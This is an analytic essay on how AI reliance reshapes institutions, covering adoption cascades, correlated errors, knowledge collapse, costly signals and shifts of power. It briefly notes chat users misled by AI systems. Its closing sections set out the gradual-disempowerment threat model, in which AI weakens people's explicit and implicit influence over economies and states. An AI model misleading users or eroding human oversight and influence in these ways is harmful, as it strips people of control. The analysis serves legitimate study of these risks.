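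They then compare a single global system with several local ones. Suppose rural doctors have first-hand knowledge of farm injuries and city doctors of traffic injuries. If each subject has its own local system that learns only from the doctors who know that subject, beliefs about both end up closer to the truth than they would without AI. If one global system replaces the local ones, beliefs about at least one subject get worse, because the system uses the same weights for both and can't favour rural doctors on farm injuries and city doctors on traffic injuries.

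The local systems' advantage depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that each local system learns from the right people and that those same people rely on it most. It also rules out a global system that weights sources differently by subject, which a language model may do to some extent. And it takes people's observations as given, whereas in models of knowledge collapse people may stop gathering them. The theorem is therefore a poor basis for forecasting what a national medical chatbot would do. But it gives an assessor a reason to find out whose judgments a system learned from, and to test it on subjects that only a minority of the profession knows well.

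### Adoption that spreads between colleagues

The number of people who come to rely on AI may depend on how many already do. A lawyer who dislikes drafting with AI may hold out until so many colleagues use it that clients expect the same speed and prices from everyone. In his threshold models, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the group they would need to see join first, so instigators have a threshold of zero.

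His best-known example has 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts to riot, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first rioter would riot alone, because nobody else would be willing to join just one person. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, so the two crowds would look practically identical in a survey of attitudes.

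Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the general condition. Let *F*(*L*) be the number of people whose threshold is *L* or lower. In a group of *N* people, a cascade reaches everyone only if

*F*(*L*) > *L* for every *L* from 0 to *N* − 1.

Otherwise it stops at the lowest *L* for which this fails. In the altered crowd *F*(1) is 1, which isn't greater than 1, so the cascade stops after one person.

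The same condition can hold back a group that is keen to act. If 100 lawyers would each start using AI as soon as one colleague did, but not before, none of them will start. If one partner then accepts a free trial, the whole firm could follow. An assessor who interviewed the lawyers a month before the trial would have found strong interest in AI but no use of it.

Real groups are probably less delicate than Granovetter's crowd. Macy and Evtushenko let people act slightly at random, so that some join before their threshold is reached or hold back after it. In their simulations, most of the unpredictability vanished because people who joined early by chance kept the cascade going across small gaps between thresholds. Random early joiners could also start a cascade in a group with too few instigators, and these effects grew with the size of the group. One stubborn lawyer might therefore delay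 the adoption of AI in a small office for years, but is unlikely to stop it in a profession of 50,000.

Thresholds are a plausible explanation when similar teams received the same software on the same day but ended up using it at very different rates. The assessor can ask people how many of their colleagues were already using AI when they started, and compare the answers with dated usage records. A sudden jump in use is weaker evidence of thresholds, since everyone may start using AI because of a price cut or a much better model, regardless of what their colleagues do.

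### Imitation between organisations

Organisations also watch one another. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) described three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike: coercive, mimetic and normative. A hospital might adopt an AI system because an insurer it depends on demands it (coercive), because its managers are unsure what works and copy a famous hospital (mimetic), or because its doctors all learned to use the system at medical school (normative).

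Some of DiMaggio and Powell's hypotheses concern organisations with ambiguous goals and uncertain technology. Both conditions seem to fit a university deciding what to do about AI, because it can't easily say what good teaching is or predict what next year's models will do. A nervous administrator can then defend copying a respected rival, whether or not it helps students.

Organisations that copy a decision to use AI may also copy the choice of supplier, which would make their errors more correlated. Forty universities that each ran their own trials might choose eight suppliers between them. If they all followed the same prestigious university instead, they would all use the same supplier, and a mistake in how its system grades essays would affect students at all forty.

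Committee papers and contracts usually show whether managers have imitated their peers. Managers who are imitating cite what their peers have bought, adopt at about the same time even when their workloads differ, and sign before they have results of their own. An organisation that follows a peer after reading that peer's sound trial has learned from it rather than simply imitated, so the assessor should check what evidence the managers had when they decided.

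### Competition between teams

An institution can also change without anyone changing their mind. As described earlier, Sharma and colleagues conjecture that teams of people and AI win work from people working alone because the teams are faster or more capable, even though their output fits human values less well. Sharma and colleagues expect people to face this competition before they face any from AI systems acting alone.

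The speed of such a change follows from a simple formula. Let *p* be the share of a field that uses a practice, and suppose that those who use it grow by a factor of 1 + *s* relative to everyone else in each period. The ratio *p*/(1 − *p*) then also grows by 1 + *s* each period. Going from 10% to 90% of the field means going from a ratio of 1/9 to a ratio of 9, an 81-fold increase, which takes

ln 81 / ln(1 + *s*) periods.

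An advantage of 5% per period takes about 90 periods, and an advantage of 20% takes about 24. If a period is three months, that is roughly 22 years at 5% and six years at 20%.

Wills are a case where this could go badly. Suppose firms that draft wills with AI charge less, but their wills reflect clients' wishes a little less faithfully. Few clients can tell, and the difference is discovered only after the client has died. It therefore has no effect on *s*, and the cheaper firms grow as though their wills were just as good. If clients could judge the wills, some would go elsewhere. A 20% advantage from lower prices and a 15% loss of business would leave a net advantage of only 2% (1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02), and the same change would take about 222 periods. If the loss were slightly larger, AI drafting would decline.

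The advantage from using AI is uncertain. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were not significantly faster with AI, and competition doesn't favor AI use unless it improves speed, cost or quality. Courts and benefit agencies rarely lose work to a rival, so competition in the public sector would have to act through budgets and promotions, for instance if the judges who clear the most cases are promoted fastest.

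Selection can be detected as a change in which firms do the work. If two firms of equal size draft 80% and 20% of their wills with AI, then AI drafts half of all wills. If the first firm grows to three quarters of the market, AI's share rises to 65%, although neither firm has changed its practice. An assessor who has records for each firm can separate this effect from changes inside the firms. Finding that AI-using firms are growing doesn't show that AI caused the growth, because successful firms may have more money to spend on AI.

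### When diversity of systems helps

A shared system may be better than the varied human judgments it replaces. If it halves the number of wrong decisions, most claimants would be wrong to prefer the old errors just because they were independent. Independent errors cancel only when somebody combines the judgments, and a claimant whose case goes to a single caseworker doesn't benefit from the sound decisions of the other 999 caseworkers.

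When an institution combines several people's judgments, an AI system that is more accurate than each of them can still make the institution's decisions less accurate. Suppose three judges decide by majority and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the panel is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If all three instead always follow an AI system that is wrong 5% of the time, each judge makes half as many errors, but the panel is wrong in 5% of cases. The shared system would improve the panel only if its error rate were below 2.8%. An assessor therefore has to compare the system with the whole procedure it affects, including any appeal, and not with one unaided judge.

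Kim and colleagues found both effects in a simulated labour market with real CVs and job descriptions. Firms hired worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They hired best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones did, but firms still hired better because the models were more accurate. Applicants who found work did best on average when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had many offers to choose from. But many firms rejected the same weaker applicants. In a version where 20 firms used randomly chosen models and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been unsuitable for the job.

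A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In the Colombian law test, a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote provided no way to identify which one. Chen likewise found that combining models rarely beats the best one on tasks with checkable answers, and that any gain comes from models that fail on different questions. When the models were equally good, a varied group beat a uniform one.

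A second system that is both accurate and different can be hard to find. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers. The errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and one whose parameters anyone can download, but the leading models were more accurate on that test. Adding more independent judges also did not always improve the majority vote.

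Diversity therefore helps most when the systems are about equally accurate, fail on different cases, and are used in a procedure that can make use of their disagreements. It is also worth some loss of average accuracy when a thousand errors at once do more harm than a thousand spread over time, as in the agency whose appeals staff could correct only 150 decisions a day. That agency would probably gain little from letting each office choose its own supplier. It would do better to have appeals staff use a different system from the caseworkers, or none, once a test on old claims has shown that the appeals staff catch the errors the caseworkers' system makes.

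## Shared knowledge and signals that individual effort maintained

A caseworker who spends an hour working out how an unclear rule applies to a claim can decide the claim and leave a note in the office's shared file, which saves her colleagues time when the question comes up again. If she asks an AI system instead, she may decide the claim just as well in two minutes, but she learns nothing worth writing down. Saving the hour makes sense for her, because her own notes are a very small part of the file she relies on. But when every caseworker does the same, the notes go out of date and the whole office has less to consult.

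The same can happen in any institution that depends on something people used to produce as a by-product of their own work, such as shared knowledge or evidence of how much effort someone has made.

### A file that goes out of date

Suppose 10% of the notes go out of date each year and staff write ten new ones. A file of *K* notes becomes 0.9*K* + 10 a year later, so it settles at 100, where ten new notes replace the ten that go out of date. If staff who use AI write only six a year, the file settles at 60.

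Staff may also write fewer notes as the file gets worse. When there is little to consult, working out a claim by hand takes longer and succeeds less often, so more of them ask the AI instead. Suppose they write 12*K*²/(*K*² + 2,000) notes a year, where *K* is the number of notes in the file. They still write ten a year when the file has 100 notes, but only two when it has 20. New notes replace lost ones at both sizes, but only the larger file is stable. A file with slightly more than 20 notes grows back towards 100, and one with slightly fewer shrinks to nothing, so 20 is a tipping point.

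The table shows what happens to a file of 100 notes when AI reduces how many notes staff write at any given file size.

| Reduction in note-writing | File settles at, if staff ignore its size | File settles at, if they write less as it shrinks | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 20% | 80 | 65 | 31 |
| 25% | 75 | 50 | 40 |
| 40% | 60 | 0 | None, since the file always empties |

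A 25% reduction leaves 50 notes, but a 26% reduction eventually leaves none. An assessor would struggle to predict this collapse by counting notes, because after ten years of the 40% reduction, the file that will fall to zero still has 71 notes and the one that will settle at 60 has 74. It would be more useful to compare several offices and see whether staff write less where the file already has few notes.

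### The knowledge-collapse model

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, derive this kind of tipping from people's incentives. In their model, good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as what is wrong with this patient. Each person guesses two numbers, one for each kind of knowledge, and a guess is right if it is within one unit of the truth. Being right about the patient is worthless to a doctor who is wrong about the disease. The two kinds of knowledge are therefore complements, meaning more of one makes the other more valuable.

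The model measures knowledge as precision, which is one divided by the variance of the remaining error. Someone who puts in effort *e* knows her own case with precision

*Y* = σ⁻² + λ<sub>I</sub>*e* + τ,

where σ⁻² is what she knew beforehand, λ<sub>I</sub>*e* is what she learns through effort, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice about her case. Her effort also adds a little to the general knowledge that her community shares. If *X* is that shared stock and *I* is the size of the community, then

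1/*X*(*t* + 1) = 1/[*X*(*t*) + λ<sub>G</sub>*Ie*(*t*)] + Σ².

Here λ<sub>G</sub> measures how much of each person's learning reaches everyone else, and Σ² measures how fast the world changes, for instance as new diseases appear. These changes make the stock of knowledge outdated, much as rule changes make the office's notes outdated.

Each person chooses the effort at which a little more would cost her as much as it gained her:

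*e*<sup>α−1</sup> = Δλ<sub>I</sub>*G*(*X*)*g*(*Y*).

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. On the right, Δ is the extra value of being right about both facts, *G*(*X*) is the chance of being right about the general one, and *g*(*Y*) is how much a little more precision improves her chance of being right about her own case. Her contribution to everyone else's knowledge doesn't appear in the equation because it is too small to affect her.

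Effort therefore helps her more when there is more general knowledge to apply, and less when the AI's advice is good. Suppose advice raises her precision *Y* from 1 to 4. Her chance of being right about her own case rises from 68% to 95%, but the benefit of a little more precision falls by 89%, so she has much less reason to study the case herself. In the basic model, the AI replaces only what she would have learned about her own case, but the general knowledge she would have produced is lost too, because both come from the same effort.

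Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1), which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its benefit falls by 1%. Knowledge can get trapped at zero only if effort responds strongly, with ε above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% cut in the benefit reduces effort by about a third.

The threshold of 4 comes from how effort responds when the stock is already very small. Halving such a stock cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. It also cuts the effort people choose to make, to a half if ε is 2 and to an eighth if ε is 6. When ε is above 4, chosen effort falls faster than the effort needed and the stock drifts to zero, but when ε is below 4, it falls more slowly and the stock recovers.

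More accurate AI reduces general knowledge in both cases. If the elasticity is below 4, the stock of general knowledge still settles above zero. With a higher elasticity, there is a tipping point, as in the office example, and more accurate AI raises it until, past a certain accuracy, the community loses its general knowledge no matter how much it started with.

### Why welfare can fall as advice improves

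In this model, better advice never harms the person who receives it, since she could ignore it, but it harms the people after her because she leaves them less general knowledge. Small improvements in a poor AI system do more good than harm if people still learn a lot for themselves. As advice improves, each further gain in accuracy helps less, and each further loss of general knowledge matters more because less of it remains. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on how much people know about their own cases beforehand, long-run welfare peaks at one level of accuracy and falls beyond it.

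In the model's most extreme case, welfare falls to zero even though the AI's advice is nearly perfect. This result depends heavily on the assumption that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. But a patient who takes the right pill gets better even if neither she nor her doctor understands the disease. Where people can follow good advice without understanding it, losing general knowledge should harm them less, at least until something happens that the advice doesn't cover.

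Individually reasonable uses of AI can also reduce overall welfare by making later AI systems worse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) models a loop in which people use AI because it makes them more productive, their AI-written material enters the training data of later systems, and those systems get worse.

### What happened to Stack Overflow

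Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public, resembles the office file on a much larger scale. A programmer who tracks down a rare fault benefits mostly from having a working program, and writing up the answer mostly helps strangers. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), who found that the number of questions on the site fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. The number has kept falling since.

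Most of the questions that disappeared seem to have been easy ones. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. These are shares, so the number of advanced questions could also have fallen, if the total number of questions fell by more than 72%.

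Han and colleagues also report that easy questions declined in popular topics, on which AI models have the most training data, but not significantly in rare ones. But the estimates for basic questions are almost the same size. The weekly decline in their share steepened by 0.13 percentage points in popular topics and 0.11 in rare ones, and the estimate for rare topics is less certain. The difference therefore gives little support to the model's prediction that people stop learning for themselves first where AI is most accurate.

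The amount of knowledge lost in the decline is harder to estimate. The fall in questions probably overstates the loss, because another beginner's question about loops adds little to a site that answered it ten years ago. Some of the discussion may also have moved to private chats and company wikis, as Kallel and El Louadi point out. A solution in a company wiki still helps the programmer's colleagues, but not strangers. The decline is still worrying because every new programming tool starts with easy questions that nobody has answered yet.

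The effect doesn't extend to every place where people ask strangers for help. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities for practical advice, such as legal and technical help, with 90 hobby communities over the same months. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts became slightly more common, but not by enough to hide even the smallest decline that earlier research reported for Reddit.

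Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. At some of these dates they found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of communities were already growing at different rates. They conclude that the earlier estimates, including the one for Stack Overflow, could reflect such drift. This is a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 25%, but they measured drift between communities on Reddit, so their result doesn't show that Stack Overflow would have declined without AI. The site probably did lose contributions to AI, which gives the model's first step some support in one field. The model predicts collapse only if a smaller stock of shared knowledge also leads to less effort, and nobody has yet observed that feedback.

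### What the critics say is missing

Kallel and El Louadi's most damaging objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. Acemoglu and colleagues work out what would happen above and below an elasticity of 4, but they don't estimate the elasticity for any real profession. Doctors and lawyers may keep learning because their licences, reputations and legal liability require it. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where compulsory training sets a minimum. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams that received AI assistants at different times to see how much each team's public contributions fell. They concede that this would measure only visible contributions in the short run, whereas collapse depends on how people adjust over many years.

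They also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, has added a great deal to what all biologists can use. An assistant could also help the caseworker turn a rough solution into a clear note. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to include a steady supply of AI-generated knowledge. This keeps the stock of general knowledge from falling to zero, although more accurate advice still reduces it. But the supply in that extension is fixed. If it grew with the accuracy of the advice, as Kallel and El Louadi expect, better AI might increase general knowledge overall. This seems more likely in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, than in a benefits office, where an error in a plausible answer may go uncorrected until a tribunal rules on it.

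*Your LLM needs a grandmother*, an essay written in response to the model, criticises how it represents the population. Everyone in the model lives for one period and produces general knowledge only by accident. Real communities also contain older people who teach, edit textbooks and check other people's work. The essay compares them to grandmothers in human evolution, who put their effort into their dependants' survival. Because these older people don't do this work to solve problems of their own, AI advice gives them little reason to stop.

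Even a few of them could matter a great deal. In the benefits office, a 40% reduction in note-writing eventually emptied the file. If one retired officer added a note every year regardless of the file's condition, it would settle at 50 notes instead. The objection is therefore a strong argument against total collapse, but a weaker reason to expect no harm, because today's experienced people were once beginners whom someone had to hire.

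### Fewer beginners

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for several million American workers to track employment by age and occupation. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other occupations. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment elsewhere (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and most of the change comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals.

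The pattern is consistent with AI doing work that firms used to give to beginners. The declines are largest in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT.

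Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, and the jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones that AI can help with. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), which analyses 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, puts the correlation between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI at 0.77. Taken separately, high exposure to either predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the analysis includes both, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also supports the remote-work explanation, because the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022,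 several months before ChatGPT, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains after they control for remote work with data that Lambert and Schindler supplied. One analysis tracks how many young people have jobs, while the other tracks who gets hired. Lambert and Schindler don't claim to rule out an effect of AI. Their data also end in 2025, and the gap in the payroll records kept widening into 2026. Remote work probably explains part of the decline in junior hiring, but it is too early to say how much AI explains.

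How long a decline in newcomers lasts matters more to a profession's stock of expertise than what caused it. Suppose 3% of a profession's experienced members leave each year and the number of newcomers who replace them falls by a fifth. After ten years, the profession will have lost only about 5% of its experienced members, though it will eventually lose a fifth. A court or hospital could therefore cut its junior posts for a decade before the shortage of senior people became obvious, and training more would then take years.

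### Limiting accuracy and pooling knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues derive a remedy in which a regulator deliberately makes AI advice less accurate by adding random error. In the first phase, the regulator would suppress the advice completely, so that people had to learn for themselves until the stock of general knowledge recovered. In the second, AI could return with a permanent limit on its accuracy. The remedy fails if a community's stock of knowledge has already fallen too low to recover even with AI switched off.

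A regulator would also have little room for error. Acemoglu and colleagues show that in a very large community, the best accuracy approaches 1/α of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses. A trap at zero requires α below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse. Nobody has measured either level for any profession.

Kallel and El Louadi think the remedy is politically unworkable in any case. A company that made its own product less accurate would lose customers to one that didn't, and a universal limit would require countries to agree on how to measure accuracy and to check one another's systems. The blog post *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* adds that the United States and, to a lesser extent, the United Kingdom have reasons to resist because they specialise in selling information and advice.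 The remedy is also ethically problematic, because a doctor would have to give today's patient worse advice than she could for the sake of patients several decades from now.

A more practical option is to spread what people learn more widely. In the model, better pooling of general knowledge always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) lists public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples. Pooling has limits, because the AI accuracy a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of its size. Growing from 1,000 members to 10,000 helps about as much as growing from 10,000 to 100,000.

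A single institution can do something similar without waiting for a regulator. The benefits office could ask caseworkers to write a short note whenever the AI settles an unclear rule, and have a senior officer check the note. The note would no longer depend on somebody spending an hour on the claim. The office would have to give people time for this, since they still gain little from it.

### When a good letter stops being informative

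Effort can also be useful to others as a costly signal, which is evidence about a person that is informative because it takes effort to produce. Suppose half the applicants for a job are strong, and that 80% of the strong ones but only 20% of the weak ones bother to write a letter that fits the job. An employer who receives such a letter can be 80% confident that the applicant is strong. If AI then writes one for 95% of each group, the employer can be only 50% confident, the same as before reading the letter.

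Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found this pattern on Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply for short programming jobs with a written proposal and a price. Before language models were widely used, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because tailored proposals came from freelancers who had spent more time on them and were more likely to finish the job. Once AI tools were common, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted who would finish.

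To estimate what this does to hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The total value of the market fell by only 1%, because the less able freelancers also charged less. Freelancers bore most of the losses, especially good ones who could no longer show they were worth a higher price.

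Real employers adapted to AI-written letters, according to *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025). The paper studied the same site in 2023, when the site gave some paying members a tool that wrote a tailored letter at one click. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell them apart, so people who still wrote their own letters lost much of the benefit. Employers relied more on freelancers' work histories, and the correlation between replies and reputation scores rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs, though they only had data for about five months after the launch. Employers seem to have replaced one signal with another, to the disadvantage of newcomers with no work history.

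### A public funder and its flood of applications

A public body usually has less freedom to change what it looks at, because it has to consider whatever people send. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had long relied on the effort of writing a grant application to limit how many it received. In a July 2025 notice, *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, it said that AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Reviewers have to read all of them, so an applicant who saves effort this way creates a great deal of work for other people.

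In response, the NIH limited each lead researcher to six applications a year and refused to consider applications that AI had substantially developed. Both rules took effect that September.

The limit is probably the more effective rule, because the NIH can enforce it without knowing who wrote the applications. It also restores some of the old signal. A researcher with ten ideas who can submit only six applications has to leave out the four she believes in least, so reviewers can again infer something about her own opinion of the ideas she submits. They can infer less about her ability to write an application. The ban is meant to protect the evidence of that ability, but it depends on recognising AI-written text, and Cui and colleagues describe the detection tools as error-prone and unreliable.

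Few researchers had ever submitted more than six applications a year, so the limit did not affect most of them. Courts and complaints bodies would find it harder to adopt a limit, because somebody with seven genuine complaints against a landlord may be entitled to a decision on each. A fee would deter people who send hundreds of complaints, but filing one would then also reflect the ability to pay. In public consultations, a hundred letters against a new road used to show that a hundred people had each given up an evening to write. An official can still check that a hundred real people sent the letters, but can no longer tell from the letters how much those people cared.

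## How reliance on AI shifts power between people and institutions

When AI-written letters no longer show an official how much residents care about a new road, the residents lose some influence over the decision, but it isn't obvious that anyone else gains it. The official may be just as worried about the next election as before. To find out whether power has shifted and to whom, an assessor has to look at what each side needs from the other and where else it could get it.

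### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling people powerful without specifying over whom. He treated power as a property of the relation between two parties, which can be people or groups. His central principle, power-dependence, is that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it:

*P*<sub>AB</sub> = *D*<sub>BA</sub>.

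In Emerson's account, party B's dependence on party A rises with how much B wants the things A controls and falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere, taking into account what B would have to give up to do so. Emerson left it to research to determine how the two factors combine. He defined A's power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, so A can have power without ever using it.

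B also has power over A to the extent that A depends on B, and A's power advantage is *P*<sub>AB</sub> − *P*<sub>BA</sub>. If two parties depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but each may still have a great deal of power over the other.

AI dependence differs from dependence in Emerson's sense, which is weaker when people can get the same thing elsewhere. Caseworkers who can't decide claims without an AI system may depend very little on the company that sells it if other companies sell one that is just as good.

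Suppose a benefits office pays a supplier £200,000 a year for an AI system. A rival offers an equally good system at the same price, but switching would cost £150,000, or £50,000 a year over a three-year contract. The supplier can then raise its price by at most £50,000 a year before the office would save money by leaving. Without a rival, the office's only alternative would be to decide claims by hand. If its caseworkers had kept their skills, this would cost £500,000 a year, so the supplier could raise its price by £300,000. If they had lost their skills, it would cost £900,000, and the supplier could raise its price by £700,000. The loss of skill therefore lets the supplier charge up to £400,000 more a year if it has no rival, but makes no difference while the rival exists. The supplier could also demand something other than money, such as access to claimants' records.

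The supplier hardly depends on the office. If the supplier has 5,000 customers of the same size, losing one costs it 0.02% of its revenue.

Emerson identified four ways to reduce such an imbalance. The office could want less from the supplier, for instance by having caseworkers decide some claims by hand. It could pay a second supplier, or join other offices and negotiate as one customer. It could also give the supplier a reason to value the relationship more, perhaps by letting it advertise the office as a model client. Emerson distinguished these from cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that the stronger party's demands bother it less. For example, an office might come to prefer short refusal letters because the system writes short ones, but it would still depend on the supplier just as much.

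### What a strike would stop

The same principle applies when an institution comes to need its staff less. Suppose an agency decides 1,000 cases a day and an AI system handles 70% of them from start to finish. A full strike would once have stopped all 1,000 cases, but now it would stop only 300. But if staff had to complete one step in every case, such as confirming the claimant's identity, a strike would still stop all 1,000. So the share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how much leverage the staff have left.

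The required step protects that leverage only if the agency can't find someone else to do it. If the step takes two minutes, 1,000 cases a day need about 33 hours of work, which five managers could cover. If it takes an hour of skilled judgment, the agency would need more than 140 people. Staff who now only click a button in each case may therefore have little power, even where the law still requires a person to click it. The step protects their leverage better if it is required by law, because abolishing it would then take a vote in parliament, whereas a manager may be able to abolish an internal requirement with a memo.

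The 30% figure can understate the effect of a strike. If the AI system takes the simple cases and the remaining 300 include every emergency payment, a strike could put almost as much pressure on the agency as before. But caseworkers also have leverage because they can refuse to carry out an instruction they think is unlawful, and nobody can do that in the 700 cases that only the AI system handles.

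### Exit, voice and power that nobody notices

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave (exit) or complain (voice). A complaint carries more weight if the person making it could leave, but when the most demanding people leave first, the organisation loses its best critics.

Claimants usually can't take their claims to another benefits office, so they have to rely on complaints, appeals and votes. Caseworkers can either raise objections or leave for another office, but depending on AI can make both harder. A caseworker who can't decide claims without the system will find it harder to explain what is wrong with its advice, and harder to move to an office that doesn't use it.

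Exit and voice are visible, but some power works without anyone leaving or complaining. The political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). The first, as *Lukes on power* (2010) explains, is prevailing when people openly disagree over a decision. The second is the ability to shape the agenda, so that some disagreements never come up for a decision. The third is the ability to shape what people want, so that they don't disagree at all. This can happen without anyone intending it. The table gives a sign of each form of influence in a benefits office.

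| Form of influence | What the assessor can look for |
|---|---|
| Exit | Whether people who disliked a change left, and what leaving cost them |
| Voice | The share of complaints and appeals that changed a decision or a rule, before and after the AI system arrived |
| Winning open disputes | Who got their way when caseworkers, managers and the supplier disagreed about the system |
| Shaping the agenda | Problems that staff keep raising but no meeting ever decides, or choices that the software doesn't offer |
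| Shaping what people want | Whether caseworkers' idea of a good decision moves towards the system's, compared with similar staff who don't use it |

The last sign is the hardest to interpret, because the system may have changed caseworkers' minds by being right. One check is to show them cases where it was clearly wrong and see whether they still defend its standard. A lack of complaints is also ambiguous. Staff may be content, they may have given up, or they may not know they have been misled, like some of the chat users Sharma and colleagues studied.

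### The six claims of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They call an economy, culture or state aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, and make six claims:

1. These systems are fairly well aligned with people today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
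3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make others worse. For example, companies can use their wealth to change the law.
6. If enough of the systems drift away from what people want, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

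Most of the argument depends on implicit influence, which is hard to notice because nobody has ever lived in a society without it. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of coffee. People can buy it without having to vote for it because companies profit from selling to people with money, and people have money mainly because companies need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States economy, and pay for work has stayed near 60% for over a century.

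States need people in a similar way. Soldiers and police officers are recruited from the population and can refuse orders, so a government that badly mistreats its people risks a coup or an uprising that its forces won't put down. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken this limit on governments by replacing many soldiers and police officers, and could help governments predict and prevent protests.

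Explicit influence weakens too, because much of it also depends on people being needed. Unions lose leverage when an employer can use AI instead of workers, and a boycott matters less when consumers have less to spend. This can happen without anyone planning it. Each company or ministry can adopt AI for ordinary reasons, and those that hold back then lose out to competitors, which at first are often teams of people and AI.

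If AI takes most jobs, the most obvious remedy is for the government to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. The fifth claim makes this remedy less reassuring. People could still buy goods, but the state would depend less on their taxes, and they would rely more on its payments. In Emerson's terms, both changes increase the state's power advantage over its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say this shifts the burden of keeping the economy aligned onto the state just as the state becomes harder to align.

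The sixth claim requires much more than the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that dependence doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment, and that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of regaining influence. An assessor studying one agency only needs to find out whether the agency depends on people less than it did, and whether those people have lost influence as a result.

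### Taxes, armies and oil

Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly (1990) for the claim that states became more inclusive and responsive partly because they relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A ruler who needs money for a war may have to bargain with the people who have it, and those people can ask for a say in government in return.

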